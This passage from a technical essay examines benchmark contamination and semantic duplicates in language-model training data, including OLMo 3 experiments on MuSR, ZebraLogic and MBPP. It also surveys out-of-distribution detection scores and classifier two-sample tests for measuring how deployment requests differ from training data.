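Some exact copies also remained. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver works out, for example, who lives in which house and owns which pet. At least 49.5% of its puzzles appeared word for word in the data for OLMo 3's last stage of fine-tuning, which rewarded correct answers. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and the team thinks the copies are the likely reason. For MuSR, a benchmark of machine-written murder mysteries, the search found no duplicates, and the highest similarities were around 0.40.

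Developers can't rely on noticing contamination during training either. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that the training data for the language model Soofi S contained paraphrased derivatives of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The developers had tracked benchmark scores through the final phase of training but saw no sudden jump, because the paraphrases were so diluted among other data that they raised the score slowly, as real learning would. The developers now check each dataset against a list of permitted parts and screen the final mixture for shared n-grams. The list is more useful against paraphrases than the n-gram screen.

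### Does training on duplicates help?

A duplicate makes a request less new in a useful sense only if the model learns from the duplicate. To test whether it does, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's problems, then tested it on both halves. They call the duplicated half "seen" and the other half "unseen".

They produced the duplicates artificially. MuSR builds each mystery from a tree of facts about the suspects, so they could have a language model write a new story from the same tree, or change branches that did not affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, reordered the clues and replaced categories, for example colours with shapes. For MBPP, they wrote new task descriptions and Python solutions, and ran the solutions to check that they worked. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the reasoning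 that OLMo 3 learned from.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the seen and unseen halves. Ranges cover several kinds of duplicate or several sources of similar items.

| Fine-tuned on | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
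| Similar items that are not made as duplicates (whole benchmark) | 65.3–68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

The benefit of semantic duplicates depends on the benchmark. On MuSR, they helped as much as exact copies, and the unseen half improved as much as the seen half. On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped with the copied problems, while semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves by about 8 points. The MBPP results are noisy, however, and the team reports unexplained differences of about 6 points between the two halves. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates brought almost no gain, and combining all three changes to the puzzles lowered the score.

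Training on items chosen only for their high cosine similarity to the test problems brought no clear gain on any benchmark. This suggests that embedding similarity poorly predicts what a model can learn from a text, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Even the closest texts to the MuSR mysteries had a similarity of only about 0.40. The selected items also apparently came from OLMo 3's own fine-tuning data, and a model may gain little from items it has already learned.

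### Training with a natural share of duplicates

In these experiments the model trained almost entirely on duplicates, whereas real training data contain few of them. The team used MBPP to estimate how often duplicates occur naturally. About 40% of the sampled pairs in the most similar 0.1% were duplicates, which implies that roughly 0.04% of training items duplicate any given problem.

This estimate is rough. Applied to the 350 million or so texts compared with each problem, it implies about 140,000 duplicates per MBPP problem, but the paper elsewhere reports tens to a hundred, presumably counting only the matches that the judge read. The rate should also be much lower for most other problems, because MBPP consists of very common programming tasks, such as picking the even numbers out of a list.

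The team then built a fine-tuning set of 10,000 items that included four duplicates for each of 125 MuSR mysteries. Four duplicates match the estimated rate for each mystery, but together the duplicates make up 5% of the set. The team compared this mixture with a clean one and with one containing exact copies. The next table shows the MuSR scores for the seen and unseen halves after ten passes through the data.

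| Model | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.5 / 51.0 | 69.4 / 62.4 | 75.5 / 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4 / 59.0 | 73.6 / 68.9 | 99.2 / 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.3 / 63.3 | 77.6 / 74.7 | 100.0 / 75.0 |

Compared with clean data, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the seen half by 13 to 17 points and on the unseen half by 10 to 11. Most of the gain on the seen half therefore came from something that also helped with mysteries the model had not seen in any form. But after five passes, OLMo 3 showed no reliable difference between the clean data and the semantic duplicates. It had also started at about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two suspects.

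The experiment shows that a small share of duplicates can matter when they come late in training and the model sees them repeatedly. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of duplicates scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

### Shallow generalization

Spiesberger and colleagues call these gains "shallow generalization", meaning improvement that extends to duplicates of the training items and to other items from the same benchmark, but no further. They argue that this explains part of the recent rise in benchmark scores, because growing training sets contain more and more items that resemble benchmark problems. They say the rise mixes this effect with real improvement.

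The evidence that the gains go no further comes from control benchmarks, which test a related skill with different problems, and it is the weakest part of the argument. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles that its creators called "undoable" for GPT-3. OLMo 3 scored about 28% before and after training, but a small model might stay at that level even if its reasoning had improved. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions that have little to do with logic grids. The control for MBPP was HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, and the score on it rose from 55.3 to 67.0 after training on semantic duplicates. The team suggests that its duplicates were unusually rich and demanded some generalization. That may be right, but it would mean that this part of the gain was not shallow.

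OLMo 3 may also have learned a method from its teacher. Opus 4.5 solves 91.6% of the MuSR mysteries, and OLMo 3 reached about 87% after learning from its reasoning. With GPT-4.1 mini as the teacher, which solves 84%, OLMo 3 reached about 82%. OLMo 3 scored higher with the better teacher, which suggests that it was learning how to solve such mysteries as well as what they contain. The mysteries all come from the same generator and are solved by checking means, motive and opportunity, so a model that learns to check those three things will do well on all of them. Whether that counts as a real skill or a shallow one depends on how often it is useful outside these mysteries.

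If duplicates of some problems help with others of the same type, as the result on the unseen halves suggests, a deployment request can benefit from training even when the training data contains no duplicate of it. The lack of a duplicate shows that the problem is new, but the model may still have had plenty of practice with similar problems.

### Calibrating similarity against the training data itself

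A judge settles whether two texts pose the same problem. A different question is whether requests are as close to the training data as the training items are to each other. This gives a raw similarity such as 0.45 a meaning without requiring anyone to judge pairs. For each request, one computes the similarity to its closest training item, as in the working definition. As a baseline, one does the same for each training item r, leaving r itself out:

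b(r) = the maximum of cos(φ(r), φ(r′)) over all other items r′ in R

If the requests came from the same distribution as the training items, the two sets of values would look almost the same. As an invented example, suppose 95% of the coding agent's training requests have a neighbour with a similarity of at least 0.62. About 5% of the deployment sample should then fall below 0.62. If 14% do, the share of poorly matched requests is about 9 percentage points higher than expected.

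Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, made this comparison for 2,546 training questions about Islamic ethics, law and theology written by three teams of experts. The team leaders later wrote 150 new questions to test the model. The embedding network gave nearly all pairs a high similarity, so the researchers subtracted the average training embedding from every embedding and rescaled the results. Two randomly chosen training questions then typically had a similarity of about 0.

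The new questions had a median similarity of 0.45 to their closest training question, only slightly below the 0.50 among the training questions themselves. But when the researchers read the 150 new questions, they found only six that closely rephrased a training question and none that copied one verbatim. A request can therefore be as similar to the training data as a typical training question is and still pose a new problem.

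Repetition in the training data can distort the baseline. One of the three teams had written many of its training questions in several versions, so each of these had a near copy, which raised the team's baseline to 0.72. The team's new questions scored 0.48, but they were about as close to the training data as the other teams' new questions, so the gap exaggerates the shift. Removing repeats before computing the baseline, or leaving out all versions of a question together, would avoid the problem.

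*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison, but with benchmarks in place of training data. The study had 12 language models write 420 questions and checked whether these merely restated three public benchmarks. Between 90 and 98% of the questions were less similar to a given benchmark than a typical benchmark item was to its own closest neighbour. In MMLU, one of the three benchmarks, 5% of items are nearly identical to another item, with a similarity of 0.985 or more, so a threshold set at that level would count almost anything as new.

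Margalit and colleagues' search flagged five pairs as duplicates, but after reading them they accepted only one, a question about the world's largest desert that was identical in both sets. Two pairs involved trains but asked for different quantities. Another differed only in the year of a US presidential election, 2024 or 2032, and the 2032 version was meant to be unanswerable. The questions in the fifth pair both asked, in different words, what causes the seasons. Margalit and colleagues describe this as a shared elementary fact and do not count it, but under the rule used for OLMo 3 the pair would almost certainly count as equivalent.

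### Choices that change the answer

One such choice is the embedding network. In their study of copying, Barmina and colleagues used two networks to measure how close their prompts were to 10,000 random training documents. For Dolma 3, the average similarities to the closest document were as follows.

| Text | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | bge-m3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentences from volunteers | 0.464 | 0.532 |
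| Sentences from unseen sources, chosen for closeness | 0.485 | 0.556 |
| Sentences from other training documents | 0.489 | 0.563 |

Both networks ranked the three kinds of text in the same order, but a threshold of 0.51 would classify the average training sentence as new under the first network and the average everyday sentence as familiar under the second. The numbers therefore need to be compared with those for training sentences. By that comparison, the sentences chosen for closeness were almost as near to the training data as the training sentences themselves.

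Text length also affects which examples a search finds. When Barmina and colleagues selected the sentences closest to the training data, they first subtracted the average similarity of sentences of the same length, so that longer ones would not have an advantage. The training texts also have to be split into chunks, and a ten-line function has little influence on the embedding of a 2,000-token chunk that contains it. Smaller chunks make such a function easier to find, but there are more of them to embed and search.

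The share of the corpus searched has an even larger effect on rare problems. If a request has k duplicates in the full corpus and one embeds a random fraction f of it, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

A 1% sample has about a 10% chance of containing at least one duplicate of a request that has 10 duplicates in the corpus, a 63% chance if the request has 100, and a 95% chance if it has 300. A search like the one for OLMo 3 will therefore miss most pretraining duplicates of uncommon problems, and reading further down the list of matches can't recover them. Sampling harms calibration much less, because a smaller sample lowers the similarities of both the requests and the held-out training items. For the coding agent, 10,000 sampled documents may be enough to tell whether the log as a whole is unusual, but finding the one forum answer that matches the customer-table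 request could require searching the entire corpus.

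## Scoring how typical or distant a single input is

Finding a training example that matches a request may require searching the whole corpus if the request is uncommon. A method that needs less computation is to summarise the training data once, for example as an average embedding or a trained model, and then score how unusual each new request is compared with that summary. Researchers call it out-of-distribution (OOD) detection when they add a threshold to such a score to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

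To evaluate a score, researchers mix held-out items from the training dataset (familiar items) with items from a different dataset (foreign items). The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random foreign item gets a more unusual score than a random familiar one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing, and a value near 0 means the score ranks the items backwards. Another common measure is the share of foreign items that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar items pass. Papers call this miss rate FPR95.

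### Five ways to score an input

A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every training point and adds the bumps up. With Gaussian bumps of width h, called the bandwidth, the estimated density at x is

p(x) = the average of c · exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²) over all training points xᵢ

where c is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, used this method to find the thinly covered regions of six small tables of data, including measurements of wines. They rescaled the columns, set h to 0.3 and treated the 10% of training points with the lowest density as the extrapolation region. The 10% is a convention, since even perfectly ordinary data have a lowest tenth.

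The method works for data with a few columns but not for an embedding. Suppose the training points come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. Two random points in d dimensions are about √(2d) apart, which is 2 in two dimensions and 45 in 1,000. At h = 0.3, the height of a bump 45 units from its center is less than 10^−4,800 of its peak. Every new point therefore gets a density of practically zero, whether it is typical or bizarre. Wider bumps avoid the zeros but blur the differences between regions.

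A generative model, a neural network that learns to give its training data high probability, can estimate density without bumps. For text, a language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The usual score is perplexity:

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/T) · the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all T tokens)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Dividing by T matters because every extra token lowers the total probability. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reports that the undivided probability depends heavily on length. The same calculation works for text an agent reads from its environment.

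The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding z lies from the centre of the training embeddings, relative to how much they vary in that direction:

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the training embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The formula gives the squared distance. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A request 10 units from the mean along the first coordinate scores 1, while a request 10 units away along the second scores 100. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) separated 2,000 toxic texts from 10,000 ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.944 using Mahalanobis distance, compared with 0.733 using straight-line distance from the mean, which doesn't adjust for covariance.

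The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an input to its k-th closest training embedding. With k = 1, it is the distance d(x, R) in the working definition. A larger k, such as 10, prevents a single stray training item from making its surroundings look familiar. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, this score can detect an empty region near the centre of the data, such as the space between cake recipes and database migrations.

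A classifier, a model that picks one of a fixed list of labels, gives each label a probability. The highest probability is its confidence, and low confidence counts as a sign that the input is unlike the training data.

| Score | What it needs | Cost per input | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | All training points and a bandwidth | Distances to all training points | How thickly the data lie around the input |
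| Perplexity | A language model trained on the reference set | One pass through the model | How predictable the wording is |
| Mahalanobis distance | The mean and covariance of the training embeddings | One embedding and a matrix calculation | Distance from the centre, relative to the spread |
| k-th nearest neighbour | Stored training embeddings | One embedding and a search | How empty the neighbourhood is |
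| Classifier confidence | A classifier with fixed labels | Nothing beyond the normal prediction | How clearly one known label wins |

### The likelihood paradox

Likelihood can fail completely as a score of how foreign an input is, although it seems the most principled of these scores because a foreign input should be improbable under a good model of the training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported this failure in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a model that computes an exact density for each image, on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then used it to score the SVHN photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood, the CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in an image, that gap makes the density of a typical house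 number about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than test images of clothing (1.833 bits versus 2.958, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood). Two other kinds of generative model showed the same pattern. A model trained on house numbers gave the CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, so the pattern did not hold in reverse.

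Yet the model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number. A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions shows how a region can have high density and still produce no samples. Its log-density is

log p(x) = a constant − ‖x‖²/2

so the densest point is the origin. For a random sample, ‖x‖² is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each with an average of 1. The sum is therefore about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45, and the sample lies about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from the origin. Nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34. The density at the origin is e^500 times that of a typical sample, but there is almost no space near the origin. A ball with half the radius of another has only 1/2^1000 of its volume.

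A foreign dataset with the same mean as the training data but less variation would lie closer to the centre and so get a higher density. This fits the explanation Nalisnick and colleagues derived for a restricted version of Glow, in which the density gap between the two datasets depends on their means and variances and on the curvature of the model's log-density.

Text embeddings appear to have a similar shape. Ganguly and colleagues embedded 10,000 ordinary instructions in 1,024 dimensions and found that their distances from the mean closely followed the Gaussian prediction. The mean has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, but hardly any real instruction lies near it. The match concerns only distance from the mean, so the instructions may still form separate clusters.

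### Typicality tests

If familiar inputs have a characteristic likelihood, an input with a much higher one should also count as suspicious. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this idea into a test for a batch of M inputs:

ε = | the batch average of −log p(x) − the training average of −log p(x) |

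The threshold was the value that 99% of batches of M inputs from held-out familiar data stayed below. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of house-number batches at M = 2 and all of them at M = 10, compared with about 1% of familiar batches. Much of this power comes from averaging, so the test is better suited to comparing datasets than to judging one request.

Even large batches do not help when two datasets have the same average likelihood. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR photographs almost the same likelihoods as the faces, and the test could not separate the two datasets with batches of 200.

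Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the choice of what to check is arbitrary. In the Gaussian example, the origin has an atypical length, but the average of its coordinates is typical, because that average is close to 0 for nearly every sample. The point whose coordinates are all 1 has the typical length of 31.6, but its average is more than 30 standard deviations above 0.

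Density also depends on how one records the data. Suppose a quantity x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If one records x² instead, values near 0 become the densest, although the cases are the same. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that, under weak assumptions, a reversible change of coordinates can give every point the same density. After such a change, neither density nor typicality can identify an outlier, even with a perfect model. The argument covers continuous data, including embeddings, but not the probability of a string of tokens, which has no such coordinates to change.

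### Likelihood ratios

The ratio of two densities avoids this problem because a change of coordinates affects both in the same way:

S(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

The density of familiar inputs is p_in, and the density of foreign ones is p_out. If both are known, no score separates the two groups better than the ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x), by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

An example from Li and colleagues shows why p_in, the density of familiar inputs, is not enough on its own. Familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and foreign values follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of p_in ranks inputs by their distance from 0, so it gives −2 and 2 the same score. But at −2 the familiar density is about 400 times the foreign density. Ranking by distance from 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.86, and ranking by the ratio of the two densities gives 0.92.

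Nobody knows p_out. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, point out that using likelihood alone amounts to assuming that foreign inputs are spread uniformly, which for text would mean mostly random strings. They instead use a pretrained language model to approximate p_out and a fine-tuned copy of it to approximate p_in. A text then looks foreign if fine-tuning has not made it more probable.

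They tested this with posts from online discussion groups as the familiar data. The table gives the AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Foreign texts | Likelihood alone | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Short passages for an inference task | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |

The value of 0.008 is probably due mostly to length, because Zhang and colleagues used the total probability, which favours short texts. Length may also raise the ratio's score, since a small gain per token adds up over a long familiar post. But the ratio also scored 1.000 on full reviews, where the difference in length is smaller, so length cannot explain the whole result.

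The method's success depends on the second model, which stands in for p_out. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) compared several ways of distorting images to build this model, again with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data. The mean AUROC ranged from 0.139 to 0.901 depending on the distortion. With one distortion, the AUROC fell from 0.995 for the darkest house numbers to 0.312 for the brightest.

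A similar correction works for distances. Mahalanobis distance is, up to constants, the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian, as Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They subtracted the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to general web text. For a summariser trained on BBC articles, this raised the AUROC for spotting CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.651 to 0.828.

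### Distance, uncertainty and foreignness

Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores do not measure the probability that an input came from a different distribution, which is a deeper flaw than poor tuning. Feature distance measures how far an input's representation lies from those seen in training, and confidence measures how sure a classifier is about which known label fits.

In one experiment, a classifier trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks labelled those classes with 95% accuracy. Mahalanobis distance on its internal features was barely better than guessing at detecting pictures of dogs, with an AUROC of 0.537. Telling cats from vehicles requires no feature that separates cats from dogs, so the dogs' features were close to the cats'. Another classifier, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

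Confidence did poorly with larger models too. Across 14 image models and three foreign datasets, with ImageNet photographs as the familiar data, the average miss rate was 66.5%. Familiar images can also produce low confidence, for instance when a photograph shows several objects and has more than one correct label.

The team tested several remedies. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but choosing them required examples of the foreign data, and the best features for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others. Adding an "anything else" label, trained on cups and skyscrapers, worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters. Measuring the uncertainty that comes from having limited data worked less well as the training set grew, because more data reduces that uncertainty without making foreign inputs any less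 foreign.

Larger models trained on broader data did better. The miss rate for confidence was 71 to 83% with a small network, ResNet-18, and 45 to 56% with the largest model, which was trained on internet-scale data. Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on both familiar and foreign features. Its remaining error was over 5% even for the largest model, and they treat this error as irreducible. This claim is too strong because a non-linear method might separate features that a linear one cannot.

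Their more basic point still holds despite this objection. Suppose the training data are split evenly between dogs of 1,000 breeds and cats of 10 breeds. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, which is useless for someone who wants to detect other species. The user has to decide which differences matter, just as they do when choosing a representation for a novelty rate.

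### Changes of background and changes of meaning

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* divides an input's features into semantic features, which help determine the correct label (such as "beautifully" in a favourable review), and background features, which don't (such as whether the review is about a film or a book). The study compared the confidence of a fine-tuned classifier with the perplexity of a fine-tuned language model of similar size on 14 pairs of datasets. The table gives the AUROC for six of these pairs, along with the change in the classifier's accuracy on the out-of-distribution data, in percentage points.

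| Familiar data | Foreign data | What changes | Perplexity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News on 5 topics | News on 36 other topics | Meaning | 0.602 | 0.789 | No correct label |
| Wikipedia, 4 categories | Wikipedia, 10 other categories | Meaning | 0.754 | 0.888 | No correct label |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | Film reviews (SST-2) | Background | 0.989 | 0.859 | −9.3 |
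| Inference task (SNLI) | Inference task (RTE) | Background | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 |
| Inference task (RTE) | Inference task (SNLI) | Background | 0.812 | 0.451 | +6.9 |

Classifier confidence worked better than language model perplexity in both comparisons where the meaning changed, while perplexity worked better in 11 of the 12 where the background changed. This is expected, because a classifier learns to ignore anything irrelevant to its labels, while a language model has to predict every word. But perplexity can be misleading, because repeating a phrase makes a text much more predictable and so makes it seem more familiar.

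### Catching errors instead of foreign inputs

The best defence of these scores is that a developer may not need to know where a request came from. If scores are high when the system is likely to fail, the developer can send high-scoring requests to a person, and missing a request from outside the training distribution does no harm if the system handles it well.

The 12 background comparisons support this defence. In five of them, accuracy fell by more than 6 points, and the AUROC of confidence was between 0.76 and 0.86. In the other seven, accuracy fell less or rose, and the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.67. So confidence was poor at detecting foreign text mainly where there was little extra error to detect. Perplexity's performance did not split this way. It flagged the business reviews almost perfectly, even though the classifier did slightly better on them than on its own film reviews.

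The same reasoning weakens one of Li and colleagues' results. They tested BART, a language model fine-tuned on the inference dataset MultiNLI, and found that confidence scores failed to flag about 96% of examples from a different dataset, SNLI. But in the 2021 study, a different classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 80.4% on SNLI, compared with 84.8% on its own test data. If BART did about as well, it classified most of the unflagged examples correctly, so they needed no warning.

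Ren and colleagues used the idea to withhold summaries and translations that were likely to be poor, a procedure they call selective generation. Perplexity predicted quality reasonably well for inputs similar to the training data, but combining it with their distance score worked much better for inputs that differed from that data.

This defence does not help with the dogs that the model confidently labelled as trucks. It also changes what the score measures, from novelty to risk of error. A familiar but difficult request can have a high risk of error, so the share of requests flagged as risky is not the share that are novel.

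### Recent tests on language models

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of scoring inputs to a news summariser and an English–French translator. The table gives the mean AUROC over four foreign datasets for summarisation and eight for translation. Perplexity is computed on the text each model generated.

| Score | Summaries | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 0.638 | 0.723 |
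| Mahalanobis distance of the input | 0.884 | 0.710 |
| k-th nearest neighbour of the input | 0.804 | 0.710 |
| AP-OOD on the input | 0.989 | 0.748 |

The paper's own method, AP-OOD, addresses a flaw in averaging token embeddings to represent a text. Suppose every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (1, −1) and another near (−1, 1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so a score based on the average cannot distinguish them. AP-OOD learns which tokens to give more weight. It helped greatly with summaries but much less with translation, where its miss rate was still 75%.

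Hofmann and colleagues think perplexity did worse on summaries because an article has many good summaries, so the model is uncertain even on familiar articles. Results for perplexity also vary between studies of the same task. On foreign sentences from medicine, computing and film subtitles, Ren and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.36, while Hofmann and colleagues measured 0.73 to 0.91. Both teams trained translation models on the same English–French dataset, but Ren's team trained for 2 million steps and Hofmann's for 100,000. The difference in training length may not be why their results differ.

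Findings on fine-tuning also conflict. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a study of the LLaMA models in which fine-tuning on the familiar data could improve detection of foreign inputs. Ganguly and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning broke up the clusters that a pretrained model forms for each domain, leaving gaps where foreign inputs go undetected.

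These experiments define "familiar" by one modest dataset, such as BBC articles or discussion posts. Scoring a request against everything a large chat model has learned is much harder. Hofmann and colleagues list three obstacles: developers keep the training data secret, the data are so broad that it is hard to find examples clearly outside them, and training in several stages leaves it unclear which distribution counts as familiar. They did test a model built like today's chat models, but it had only 160 million parameters. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) adds that natural language has no agreed distribution from which to define "out-of-distribution".

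### Choosing a score for the coding agent

The company with the 10,000 logged requests can avoid most of these obstacles by using its fine-tuning data as the reference set. Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour is a sensible main score because it requires few assumptions about the shape of the data and identifies the examples behind each result. The company could set k to 10 and, as with cosine similarity, set the threshold at the distance that 95% of held-out practice requests stay below.

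Mahalanobis distance is useful if the company has to score requests live or cannot keep the practice requests, since it needs only a mean and a covariance matrix. The company should also treat unusually small distances as suspicious.

A likelihood ratio would give a second measure, but the agent itself is a poor choice for p_in. Its practice tasks rewarded actions that passed a check, which does not train a model to estimate how probable different requests are. The company would do better to fine-tune a copy of the base model on the text of the practice requests, then compare the copy's average log-probability per token with the base model's.

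Perplexity alone would be misleading, because a request containing 2,000 nearly identical log lines is very predictable even if its content is unusual. Confidence does not apply directly, since the agent has no fixed list of labels. A classifier that sorts requests into types would confidently label the customer-table request "migration", even if something in the repository made it unusual.

Whichever score the company uses, its engineers should read perhaps 50 flagged requests and 50 unflagged ones. If many of the flagged requests are routine edits with a long error message attached, the company should embed each request's instruction separately from the pasted text and score the log again.

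## Testing whether two datasets differ as a whole

Scoring inputs one at a time identifies unusual requests but can miss a change in how often familiar ones appear. Measuring that change requires comparing the whole deployment log with the whole training set, most commonly by training a classifier to tell them apart.

### The classifier test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the procedure in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016). The company takes equal numbers of practice and logged requests and labels the practice requests 0 and the logged requests 1. It shuffles them, sets some aside, trains a classifier on the rest, and measures the fraction of held-out requests that the classifier labels correctly. If both sets come from the same distribution, no classifier can be expected to do better than guessing, and accuracy on n held-out requests varies around 50% with a standard deviation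 of 1/(2√n).

Suppose the company uses 10,000 requests of each kind and holds out 4,000 in total for testing. The standard deviation of chance accuracy is 0.8 percentage points, so an accuracy above 51.3% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. A classifier that is right 52% of the time would exceed 51.3% in about 81% of such tests, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula. With this much data, a statistically significant result may reflect a trivial difference, so the size of the difference matters more than its significance.

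### From accuracy to total variation

Total variation distance measures that size. For a training distribution P and a deployment distribution Q, it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ · the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all inputs x

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common.

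The best possible classifier labels an input "deployment" whenever Q(x) is larger than P(x). Let H be the set of those inputs. The classifier is right about a share 1 − P(H) of training items and a share Q(H) of deployment items. The average of these two shares is its balanced accuracy:

½ · [1 − P(H) + Q(H)] = (1 + TV) / 2

The last step holds because H is the set with the largest gap, as *Parallel Total Variation Distance Estimation with Neural Networks for Merging Over-Clusterings* (2019) shows. The distance is therefore 0 when the best possible balanced accuracy is 50%, and 0.8 when it is 90%.

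A real classifier is rarely the best possible one, so its accuracy gives only a minimum for the distance. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) states this minimum as the sum of the classifier's accuracies on the two datasets, minus 1. If the company's classifier correctly labels 70% of practice requests and 66% of logged ones (invented figures), the distance is at least 0.36, apart from sampling error. An accuracy near 50% may mean that the datasets are alike or that the classifier is weak.

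### A large shift with nothing new

Suppose topic A makes up 10% of training and 90% of deployment, topic B makes up the rest, and the distribution of requests within each topic is the same in both datasets. The total variation distance is ½ · (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8, and the best classifier reaches a balanced accuracy of 90% by labelling topic A "deployment" and topic B "training". But every kind of request in deployment also appears in training, so the novelty rate is zero.

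The accuracy test can also miss a small group of requests that are unlike anything in training. Suppose 100 of the logged requests, or 1%, are of this kind and the other 99% follow the training distribution exactly. The total variation distance is then only 0.01, and the best possible balanced accuracy is 50.5%. With 4,000 held-out requests, the accuracy test would detect the difference about one time in six, although a nearest-neighbour search could find all 100 new requests.

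The classifier's probabilities may still be evidence of a difference. *High Probability Lower Bounds* warns that the usual cut-off, a 50% probability of "deployment", can be a very poor choice. If the classifier assigns a probability of at least 99% to 20 of the 2,000 held-out logged requests and to none of the 2,000 practice requests, the difference is hard to attribute to chance. Engineers can then read those 20 requests.

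### Reweighting the training data

The same classifier can help predict how well the agent will do in deployment. The density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) states how many times more common an input is in deployment than in training. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that x comes from deployment, Bayes' rule gives

w(x) = [c(x) / (1 − c(x))] · (number of training items / number of deployment items)

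If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of inputs from the training data and from deployment, an input it rates 80% likely to come from deployment has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, meaning the input is four times as likely in deployment as in the training data. This relation between probability and weight is exact if the classifier's probabilities are correct. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) builds a test on it.

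Weighting each training result by w(x) turns a training average into an estimate of the deployment average. In the example above, topic A has a weight of 9 and topic B a weight of 1/9. If the agent solves 50% of A and 90% of B, its average success rate is 86% on the training mix and 54% after weighting. The estimate assumes covariate shift, meaning the mix of inputs changes but the same input would still get the same result.

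Large weights make the estimate unreliable because a few training items then determine most of it. The effective sample size expresses this as a number of equally weighted items:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

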